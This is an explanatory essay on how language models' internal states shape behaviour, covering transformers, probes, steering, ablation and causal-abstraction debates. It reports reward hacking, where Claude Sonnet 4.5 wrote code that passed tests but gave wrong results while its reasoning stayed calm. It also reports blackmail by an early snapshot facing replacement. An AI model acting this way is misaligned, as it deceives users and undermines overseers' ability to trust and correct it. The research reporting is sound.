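# How Internal Representations in AI Systems Shape Behaviour and Its Consequences

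## Internal states, dispositions and the routes to the outside

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. To make each prediction, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal states. These carry information about grammar, facts, the characters in a story and the task at hand, and some of that information never appears in the reply. Researchers can now read part of this information and change it while the model runs. This lets them ask which internal states affect what a model writes or does, which have no effect, and how someone outside could tell the difference.

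A model's text often does not reveal the internal state that shaped it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could say so, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the tests but ignored the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The team had found a pattern of internal activity that represents the concept of desperation. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they steered it strongly away from this pattern, and about 70% of the time when they steered it strongly towards it. Yet some of the cheating transcripts showed no trace of desperation. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes the written reasoning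 in them as "composed and methodical". Neither text takes these results as evidence that the model feels anything.

### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the prompt "So long and thanks for", and its last token, "for", can illustrate what happens inside a transformer.

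The model first looks up "for" in a table that holds one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In the original transformer, each list had 512 numbers. In the simplest design, the model then adds a second list that marks the token's place in the sequence. The sum is the embedding, and at this stage it is the same in any text where "for" is the fifth token.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A model may have a dozen layers or close to a hundred. Each contains an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network, which works on the one position alone. If x₁ to xᵢ are the vectors that enter a layer at positions 1 to i, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

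oᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

hᵢ = oᵢ + Feedforward(oᵢ)

and passes hᵢ to the next layer. Nothing in these two lines overwrites the stream; every component adds to it. In the early layers the vector mostly represents the current token. By the last layers it mostly represents the token to come, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the transformer chapter of an earlier draft of the book.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits u into probabilities:

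pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software around the model then draws one token at random in these proportions, or takes the most likely one. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up. If "all" is drawn, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This loop continues until the model generates a special token that ends the reply.

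Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another, so it matters most for what follows. At each position, the model computes a score for every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the weights at "it" are high for both "chicken" and "road" because "it" could refer to either. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones.

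Each step of writing therefore passes to the next one chosen token and all the internal states at earlier positions, which attention can still reach. A state that doesn't change the next token can still change one twenty tokens later.

Rhyme is a clear example, because a model given a first line ending in "fright" has to write most of the second line before it reaches a rhyme such as "night". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had active representations of candidate rhyme words at the line break. Suppressing one candidate there and inserting another changed how the second line ended. *What's the plan?* reports, using simpler methods across many models, that steering can also change the rhyme a model produces.

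A representation's effect on the output can also be delayed until the model answers a question about it. In an experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. While the model processed the user's message, they added a vector for "lightning". The word appeared only when the model named the thought it had detected, later in the reply. An observer who checked only the first few words would have concluded that the vector did nothing.

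### States, dispositions and what "private" means

An internal state consists of the activations a model produces while processing one input. A prompt changes these activations but not the weights, which are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed in use. Whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so the next conversation has to supply it again.

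A disposition is a standing tendency, stored in the weights, to behave in a certain way when certain conditions arise. A model can have a disposition that none of today's conversations triggers, just as a sugar lump is soluble even while dry. Dispositions are in one respect harder to study than states, because a researcher with access can record a state during any run, but a disposition may go unnoticed until somebody finds the input that triggers it.

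States and dispositions are connected because the weights determine which states a given input produces. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. They gave both versions the same prompts and measured activity just before the reply. After post-training, the patterns for "brooding" and "gloomy" were stronger, and those for "playful" and "exuberant" were weaker. The activity on any one prompt is a state, while the shift across prompts reflects a changed disposition. In the cheating experiment, by contrast, the researchers altered only the state and left the weights unchanged.

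A state is "private" here if it is absent from the output, though anyone with access to the activations can still read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another experiment, in which Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through the word "crookedly", the middle layers held a state associated with "orange", and sometimes one associated with "lemon". The final layers instead represented the remaining letters of "crookedly", and nothing about fruit appeared in the output.

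Who can access a model's internal states depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and record every activation. If the weights are closed, outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface, and only the developer's staff can see the activations.

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and some products hide it from the user. This reasoning still counts as output here because it consists of sampled tokens. This makes the opening case awkward for anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, because the reasoning in that case was available to read and was calm.

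### Text, code and tool calls

Everything a language model does to the world starts as tokens. What differs is what stands between the tokens and their effect.

When a model writes text for a person, its effects depend on how that person responds, and they can doubt, check or ignore it. The risk is that the text influences the reader's judgement. In one conversation that Sofroniew and colleagues examined, a user said their dead grandfather communicated by flickering the lights and controlling the television. The model answered that the user was "finding comfort in a pattern that feels meaningful", and the internal pattern for "loving" was strongly active over those words. It weakened as the reply turned to how readily human brains find patterns. This is a mild correlation, but if the internal pattern did shape the reply, the effect would be on what a possibly vulnerable person goes on to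 believe.

When a model's output is code, a machine runs it, perhaps months later and perhaps on data that nobody had in mind. One of the cheating tasks was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The tests happened to use evenly spaced numbers, which can be summed quickly by multiplying half the count by the sum of the first and last entries. The model wrote a function that checked the first ten entries for even spacing and, if they passed, applied this formula to the whole list. If the list is the numbers from 0 to 19 with the 10 replaced by 999, the first ten entries pass the check and the function returns 190, but the correct total is 1,179. No error message appears, and a user who saw the tests pass has no reason to check again.

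A tool call has the most direct effect. Developers build agents by giving a model a set of commands, such as searching the web, querying a database or sending an email, and software executes a command as soon as the model generates it. The model is still predicting tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the technical difference as nothing more than adding actions to the tokens it can generate. The practical difference is large, because the output may take effect before a person reads it. Anthropic tested an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 as an email agent in a fictional company. The model learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. According to Anthropic, the released version rarely does this. The two versions are a fair illustration of a disposition,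 because they have different weights and behave differently in the same situation.

An agent's actions also affect its later internal states, because the result of each action is added to the context as new text, which the model then processes. In the list-adding task, the desperation pattern was weak during the first attempt, grew as the model's own output failed one test after another, and fell once the shortcut passed.

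### How a small change in a score becomes a change in behaviour

An internal change does not have to overturn a model's preferred choice to matter. Suppose a model has two options at some point in a task, an honest one with a logit of 3.0 and a shortcut with a logit of 1.0. With only two options, the softmax depends on nothing but the gap between them:

p(shortcut) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.0 − 1.0)) = 1 / (1 + 7.39) ≈ 0.12

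Now let some internal change add 1 to the logit of the shortcut. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1:

p(shortcut) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.0 − 2.0)) = 1 / (1 + 2.72) ≈ 0.27

The honest option is still the most likely by a wide margin, so a single output will probably show it both before and after the change. Over 100 such decisions, though, the expected number of shortcuts rises from about 12 to about 27. If an agent faces the choice ten times in one job, and each choice is independent, the probability that it takes the shortcut at least once rises from about 72% to about 96%.

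The same internal change has no effect on the output if the software always takes the top-scoring token, because the honest option scores highest both before and after. When the software samples, it divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits, and the change then raises the shortcut's probability from about 2% to about 12%. The effect of an internal state on behaviour therefore depends partly on settings outside the model, and also on how close the options were to begin with. If the gap had been 10, adding 1 to the shortcut's logit at a temperature of 1 would have left its probability at about one in eight thousand.

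### Reading and changing internal states

Most experiments on these questions treat a concept as a direction, a line in activation space along which the concept's strength is represented. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over many texts that involve the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not. A direction usually mixes many neurons (individual entries of the activation vector), so checking neurons one at a time can miss it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note that finding such directions requires an additional tool outside the model.

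A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is decodable, but the model may not use it. For example, *Where's the Plan?* reports that probes could read the upcoming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, though only one of the models tested relied on that information there.

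Steering means adding a direction to the internal state during processing to see how behaviour changes. The internal state h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. Sofroniew and colleagues give strengths relative to the average length of the residual stream vector, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth that long.

Ablation removes a direction or a component from the internal state h. For a direction v of length one, researchers replace h with h − (h·v)v, which deletes the part of h along v and keeps the rest. If behaviour changes, something later in the computation depended on what they removed.

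A swap replaces the internal representation of one concept with that of another and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers had Sonnet 4.5 think of a sport and then name it. The model chose soccer. When they removed the "soccer" component before the answer and added an equal amount of "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

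## Criteria for saying that an internal state has consequences

A researcher who writes that an internal state "affects" a model's behaviour may mean that they predicted the behaviour from the state, that they produced the behaviour by changing the state, or that they showed the behaviour would not have happened without it. These claims need different evidence, and papers do not always distinguish them. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals with the methods behind them. Readers could take about half of the claims to be stronger than the methods support. This count is rough because it depends on what verbs such as "encodes" usually imply. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled terminology more than bad experiments.

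The six criteria below ask for progressively more.

1. The state is decodable: an outside observer can read a piece of information from it.
2. Changing the state can change the output.
3. The model uses the state as it naturally occurs, so removing or replacing it changes what the model does.
4. The effect is specific: a matched control edit, similar in size and place but without the concept in question, does not produce it.
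5. Researchers know the conditions under which the effect holds.
6. Something outside the model acts on the output.

The criteria appear roughly in the order an investigation would test them, but a state can meet a later criterion without meeting an earlier one. For example, a model may use information in a form that no existing probe can read.

### Lewis's account and Pearl's three levels

Most of these criteria go back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of causation. As Mueller and colleagues present it, an event E depends causally on an event C when E would have happened given C, and would not have happened without C. Lewis later extended this to chains, in which one event leads to another through any number of steps. This suits language models, where a state may change a token, the token may change a file, and the file may change what somebody later does. He also later allowed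 for causes that affect only how or when something happens. An internal state often has this kind of influence, since it may make a word more likely without determining whether it appears.

Mueller and colleagues also give the standard way to put a number on the effect of one internal state, called the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, z is the internal state, and m is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal. In the first term, the state has its natural value z₁. In the second, researchers have set it to z₂, and "do" indicates that they set the value themselves. The size of the effect depends on their choice of z₂, which might be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a prompt with the opposite answer.

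The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to a model that refuses some requests.

To test for association, researchers label prompts by whether the model refused and check whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing refusals. An earlier layer might represent something else that causes both these activations and, by another route, the refusal.

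In an intervention, researchers replace a model's activations and compare refusal rates with and without the edit. A difference shows that the edit changes refusal on the tested prompts. But the researchers may have found only one of several mechanisms, and the edit may fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

A counterfactual question concerns a single case. For example, if a jailbreak worked on one prompt, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer holds for that run, but extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model's parts depend on one another.

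Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next. This holds for neural networks even though a researcher can run the same prompt again with one state altered. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about models as unverifiable at present, partly because the researcher has to specify what stays fixed. If a state in a middle layer changes, all the later layers normally recompute, but the researcher can also hold some of them at their old values, which may give a different answer.

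### A model small enough to check by hand

The differences between the criteria are easier to see in a model with one equation:

Score = 2a + 3gb

The internal variables are a and b, and g is 1 if the prompt asks about b and 0 if it doesn't. The score could be the logit of a token. If a is 0.5 and b is 1, the score is 1 when g = 0 and 4 when g = 1.

A probe decodes b perfectly in both cases. If researchers set b to 0, the score stays at 1 in the first case but falls from 4 to 1 in the second, so the model uses b only when the prompt includes a question about it. In some real models, probes could likewise decode an upcoming rhyme that the models did not rely on.

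Suppose b is 0 on every prompt that users send. Steering b to 1 still raises the score by 3 whenever g is 1, even though b has never contributed to an ordinary answer. Steering alone therefore shows that changing b can change the output, but not whether b contributes to ordinary answers.

An average effect can hide the conditions under which a state matters. If g is 1 in a tenth of contexts, the average effect of a unit of b is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A unit of a adds 2 in every context, so a looks almost seven times as important on average, even though b has the larger effect whenever a prompt asks about it. The same caution applies to the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words a state tends to make a model output, because it also averages over contexts.

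Specificity matters because researchers can rarely isolate b. Suppose the direction they found for b overlaps with a, so their edit adds 1 to b and also 0.5 to a. On a prompt with g = 0, the score rises from 1 to 2, and they may conclude that b matters there. A control edit that adds 0.5 to a and leaves b unchanged produces the same rise, which shows that the change in b did not contribute to it.

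An ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the model keeps a second copy of b, called c, and uses whichever is larger:

Score = 2a + 3g × max(b, c)

With b = c = 1 and g = 1, the score is 4. Removing either b or c leaves it at 4, but removing both lowers it to 1. By Lewis's simple test, the score depends on neither copy, although the model needs one of them to score 4. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the removed state has no consequences.

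Experiments on the equation cannot settle whether anything outside acts on the score. For instance, the list-adding shortcut could do harm only if somebody ran it on an unevenly spaced list and relied on the answer. Evidence for this last link in Lewis's chain has to come from logs, users and incidents rather than activations.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to claim that a network follows a certain procedure with identifiable steps, not only that one state matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory of causal abstraction for neural networks that makes such a claim precise. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

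*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task from psychology. A child sees two pairs of objects and must say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", because both pairs match. A diamond with a square and a smile with a frown also get a "yes", because neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "no". A simple algorithm computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair does. It answers "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

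A network can do this with ordinary units. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers that stand for the first two objects, and let two hidden units compute

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are 0 if the objects match, and exactly one is above 0 if they differ, so together the two units can serve as B₁. The following swap test checks whether they do.

1. Take a base input, say two diamonds and two smiling faces. The algorithm has B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 1 and answers "yes".
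2. Take a source input with a different first pair, say a diamond and a square, for which B₁ = 0.
3. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with B₁ from the source. Now B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1, and the answer is "no".
4. Run the network on the source input and record H₁ and H₂. Then run it on the base input with the recorded values in place of its own, and let the remaining units compute as usual.
5. Check whether the network now also answers "no".

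Researchers repeat this over many pairs of inputs and report how often network and algorithm agree.

Trained networks seldom have such a neat correspondence between neurons and variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on this task in which no set of neurons corresponded to B₁. Researchers found a match only after rotating the activation space, so that each coordinate was a weighted mixture of neurons instead of a single neuron. An alignment map is a function that converts activations into such new coordinates. To perform a swap, researchers convert the activations, exchange one coordinate between the two runs, and convert back.

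Researchers usually find the map by training it, and the training rewards the map for passing the swap test. How much a pass proves therefore depends on how much freedom the map had. According to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a map with no restrictions can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Their proof needs five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
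- two different inputs never give the same activations at any layer;
- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

This result is possible because, when no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input. A complex enough map can then compute the algorithm's output after the swap and choose activations that make the network produce it. The map does the computing, and the network contributes little beyond an encoding of the input.

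Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. In each test sentence, one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the swap test succeeded 100% of the time on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear maps, the success rate came close to that only once a model had finished training. However, the non-linear maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that were missing from their own training data.

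One reply, by Geiger and colleagues, centres on that weakness. They accept the theorem and place it in an older debate: in 1988 and 1992 the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation let nearly any physical system count as running nearly any program. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a contorted map, because the map can be used to control the network, but they deny that such a map explains much. They think an explanation should also help predict what the network will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training, and a map fitted to one set of examples need not do so. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's answers on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

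Others would restrict the maps in advance. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris propose allowing only maps that fit rules linguists have already described, such as vowel harmony in Turkish, and then testing whether the matched state is necessary and sufficient. The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, and for a while this seemed a reasonable safeguard.

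*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that linear maps can fail too. In its example, a language model correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but whose output connects to nothing, so it cannot change the model's behaviour. But a linear map can tie the new neuron to the direction that controls "is" and "are". Under that map, swapping the subject's gender changes the verb, so the model wrongly appears to use gender to choose the verb.

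A more worrying case involves Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Researchers had suggested that such a model might keep a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable's value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation could not produce this change reliably, but a linear map with slightly more freedom could. After the two dimensions that the map relied on were deleted, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with an average of 99.12% after deleting two random dimensions.

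So the swap controlled the answer through a state that is barely necessary for addition. The map had combined a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one with a direction that shifts the answer by ten. The drop of about 0.3 points is a little larger than the usual variation among random deletions. Models also sometimes compensate for a missing part, as the toy model does with its second copy of b. The ablation is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that the model doesn't use this state.

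Passing a swap test shows that an edit can change the output in a chosen way. To claim that the model uses the state, researchers also need an ablation with a random control, and tests on inputs that were not used to fit the map. Passing may not even show where in the network a variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing which part of the network represents which variable of the algorithm.

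### Information that something uses

Philosophers distinguished carrying information from using it long before language models existed. The rings of a tree carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes how the philosopher Fred Dretske separated natural information, which is lawful correlation, from representation, in which a state has a role in a system's processing because of what it is about. In these terms, a successful probe shows that a state carries natural information. *Use and usability* (2026) applies a similar test to brains, arguing that if one area holds information in a convenient format but passes it to no other area, that information has no part in producing or explaining behaviour.

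In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asks what a state must do to count as a representation. He argues that having causes and effects isn't enough. A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and sets off the cartridge, but calling it a representation of the trigger adds nothing to the explanation of how the gun fires.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations in a language model represents a property. The pattern carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. One example supposes that BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. The “explanation” that BERT misclassified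 "waltzes" as a verb makes sense only if some internal state represents parts of speech and was wrong in this case.

Harding would test whether a model uses information by removing it from the activations, leaving everything else in them unchanged, and seeing whether the model does worse. Removing the information is hard because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read it. She therefore requires an edit that makes every plausible and successful probe less certain, where "plausible" might mean linear and no larger than necessary. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because one set of activations carries many kinds of information at once. In a sentence about a man with some children, an edit that removes whether each noun is singular or plural may also damage information about the sentence's structure. If the model then produced the wrong verb form, that would be little evidence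 that it had been using number, since the structural damage could also have caused the error.

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the ground that it explains nothing on its own and so doesn't belong in a diagnostic list. The disagreement matters less for the question of consequences, because a mistaken state can change an output just as a correct one can. Researchers can still use misrepresentation to test whether a state has consequences. In the task with two pairs, they can set B₂ to "different" while both faces are smiling. If the answer becomes wrong in the way the false value implies, the rest of the system was relying on B₂ for that information.

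### Same outputs from different internals

So far the comparison has been between a model and the same model with one state altered. Two separate networks can also differ internally while producing the same outputs, and it is less obvious whether such a difference has consequences.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same layout but started from random weights, and the researchers trained it conventionally to copy the Picbreeder picture.

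The networks have little in common internally. The Picbreeder network represents left-right symmetry in its early layers and reuses it throughout, and changing one of its weights may open the skull's mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing a weight smears the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation fractured, because separate parts of the network do what one part could do, and entangled, because parts that should be independent disturb each other.

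Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, which could make them worse at unfamiliar tasks and at learning new things. The evidence for this is much weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. Kumar and colleagues concede that such errors fade in larger models, but argue that the representations may still be fractured. They may be right, but without visible errors, showing this would require evidence from inside those models.

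In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove that very simple networks can produce the same outputs from different internal representations. They analyse networks with two layers and no non-linear steps, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but leaves every output the same. They could even arrange the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without harming performance. A network with such an arrangement can still have low error on new examples and be robust to noisy inputs. But to be robust to noise in its weights, a network must organise its hidden layer around the task.

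Two networks that give the same outputs can differ internally in ways that affect their outputs after further training. Suppose network A multiplies its input by 1 and then by 6, while network B multiplies by 2 and then by 3. Both return 6x. Both then take the same training step, with an input of 1, a target of 7, a loss of half the squared error, and a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight grows by 0.01 times the other weight, so A now returns about 6.37x and B about 6.13x.

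A: (1 + 0.06) × (6 + 0.01) ≈ 6.37

B: (2 + 0.03) × (3 + 0.02) ≈ 6.13

Networks A and B gave the same output for every input before the training step, but now their outputs differ for almost every input. An intervention would have revealed the difference without training, since adding 1 to the hidden value raises the output by 6 in A and by 3 in B. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two fractured representations can be equivalent on observed data and still disagree under intervention.

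Often, though, "the same outputs" means only the same average score. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), 16 of 20 pairs of networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy. The matched networks still differed internally and disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. Comparing individual outputs is enough to find such differences in behaviour.

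If two networks behave alike on every input tried so far but would differ on some new one, they have different dispositions, and that difference counts as a consequence even before anyone tries the new input. Anyone who claims such a difference should be able to say what kind of input would reveal it. A difference that appears only after further training is more debatable, because training changes the weights that produce the behaviour. But developers routinely train models further, and Geiger and colleagues list behaviour after fine-tuning among the things a good explanation should help predict. It seems right to count this kind of difference too, as long as whoever claims it specifies the training, for example by saying that two networks behave alike now but would differ after one training step towards a new target.

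Some internal differences fail even this generous test. Two networks that differ only in how their neurons are numbered give the same output for every input, and they continue to do so if they then receive identical training.

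## Probing studies: information that is present but may not be used

Most evidence about what a model's internal states contain comes from probes. A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, which is the weakest of the criteria above. Testing whether the model uses the information requires a separate experiment. Several research groups have run both kinds of experiment on the same states, and the results often conflict.

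### What a probe's accuracy shows

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's states distinguish singular from plural subjects. They run the model on a few thousand labelled sentences, record the activation vector h at one layer and position, and fit

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where p is the probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts only w and b, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then score the probe on new sentences. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen plural sentence above a randomly chosen singular one. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The vector w is also a direction in activation space, so researchers often reuse it for steering.

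A probe may score well only because the answer was already visible in the text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kinds of events would follow: changes within a character, between characters, or in the story's world. The probes beat the base rates for at least four events ahead, but they beat predictors that saw only the text so far for just the next event. Beyond that event, the models' internal states may hold no information that a careful reader couldn't work out from the story so far.

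Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a starker example from a task about the changing contents of boxes. Probes could often recover a box's original contents (accuracy 0.54 to 0.87) but seldom its current contents (0.00 to 0.29). They also found that probes become outdated as a model is trained. When a model was trained further on code, the accuracy of a probe fitted beforehand fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted along the way fell only to 0.792.

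### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned the distinction between encoding information and using it into an experimental method in *Amnesic Probing*. They worked on BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. To remove a grammatical property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this with new linear probes until none did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words.

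Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT got about 94% of words right. This figure was high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion (%) | After random deletion (%) |
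|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech is the clearest example of information that BERT uses. Deleting it, as defined by coarse labels, lowered BERT's accuracy by about 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by about 4. Accuracy recovered when Elazar and colleagues supplied the true labels as an extra input and retrained the last step, so the loss came from the missing labels. A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did no harm, which suggests that BERT doesn't use them.

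The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than the 87-point drop suggests, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states, and random deletion caused nearly as large a drop.

The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the condition. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its training task, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random deletions. This effect is small, but the other condition showed none. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carry them, unused, in the last layer, where they made the deletion. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion, but with only six data points, they could have detected only a very strong one.

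### Lagged Coupling

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tracked reading and steering over the course of training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested each model at eight checkpoints (saved stages of training) between step 1,000 and step 143,000, using four families of task. One family tested the format of the answer itself, one added distracting cues, one set the right answer against a habit the model had learned, and one added related but wrong structure. This gave 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family. Xun fixed the measures and thresholds in advance.

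The probes could read the answer almost perfectly from the start, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000. The models' own outputs took much longer. Xun scored them by the margin

s = logit of the right answer − highest logit of any other token

and asked how well this margin separated the labelled cases. For the 12-billion-parameter model the AUROC began at 0.524, close to chance, and reached 0.909 only at the last checkpoint. The 2.8-billion model went from 0.534 to 0.968, while the 1-billion model levelled off near 0.71.

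For the steering test, Xun added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, at the layer where the probe worked, and measured the average change e in the margin. Random directions of the same length gave a comparison:

z = (e − mean effect of random edits) / standard deviation of random edits

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z lay between −2 and 2, so steering along the probe's direction was indistinguishable from a random edit. Five fell outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance if the direction never mattered. Four of the five were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it slightly less likely, and all four came from the first 2,000 steps. The only positive one was the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

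Xun's explanation is that the model learns to encode the answer more strongly along the probe's direction during training, but its later layers hardly use it. In the largest model, the typical size of the state's component along that direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16. At the end of training, the edit changed the margin by about 0.1% of that size. This ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shrinks whenever the component grows, even if the edit's effect stays the same.

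Xun's planned hypotheses were that the ability to steer would appear at a definite point, and that this point would shift with model size or training time, but both tests were indeterminate. About a third of the combinations moved backwards during training. A planned side test found that larger models were harder to steer away from learned habits, but its confidence interval only just excluded zero. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found a weaker effect in the same direction as the main result.

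The 43 null results are good evidence that a high probe score doesn't guarantee a way to change behaviour, but they are weak evidence that the models ignored the information. By the end of training, most of the larger models' margins tracked the right answer, so the information reached the logits by some route. The experiment mainly shows that a small push along the probe's direction is not a way to influence behaviour.

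The edits had very small effects. No edit along a probe's direction moved the average margin by more than 0.016, and in the two largest models random edits typically moved it by about 0.03. Even a move of 0.03 would shift the probability of an evenly balanced choice by less than one percentage point. Xun answers that stronger edits, within the range tested, had no effect either.

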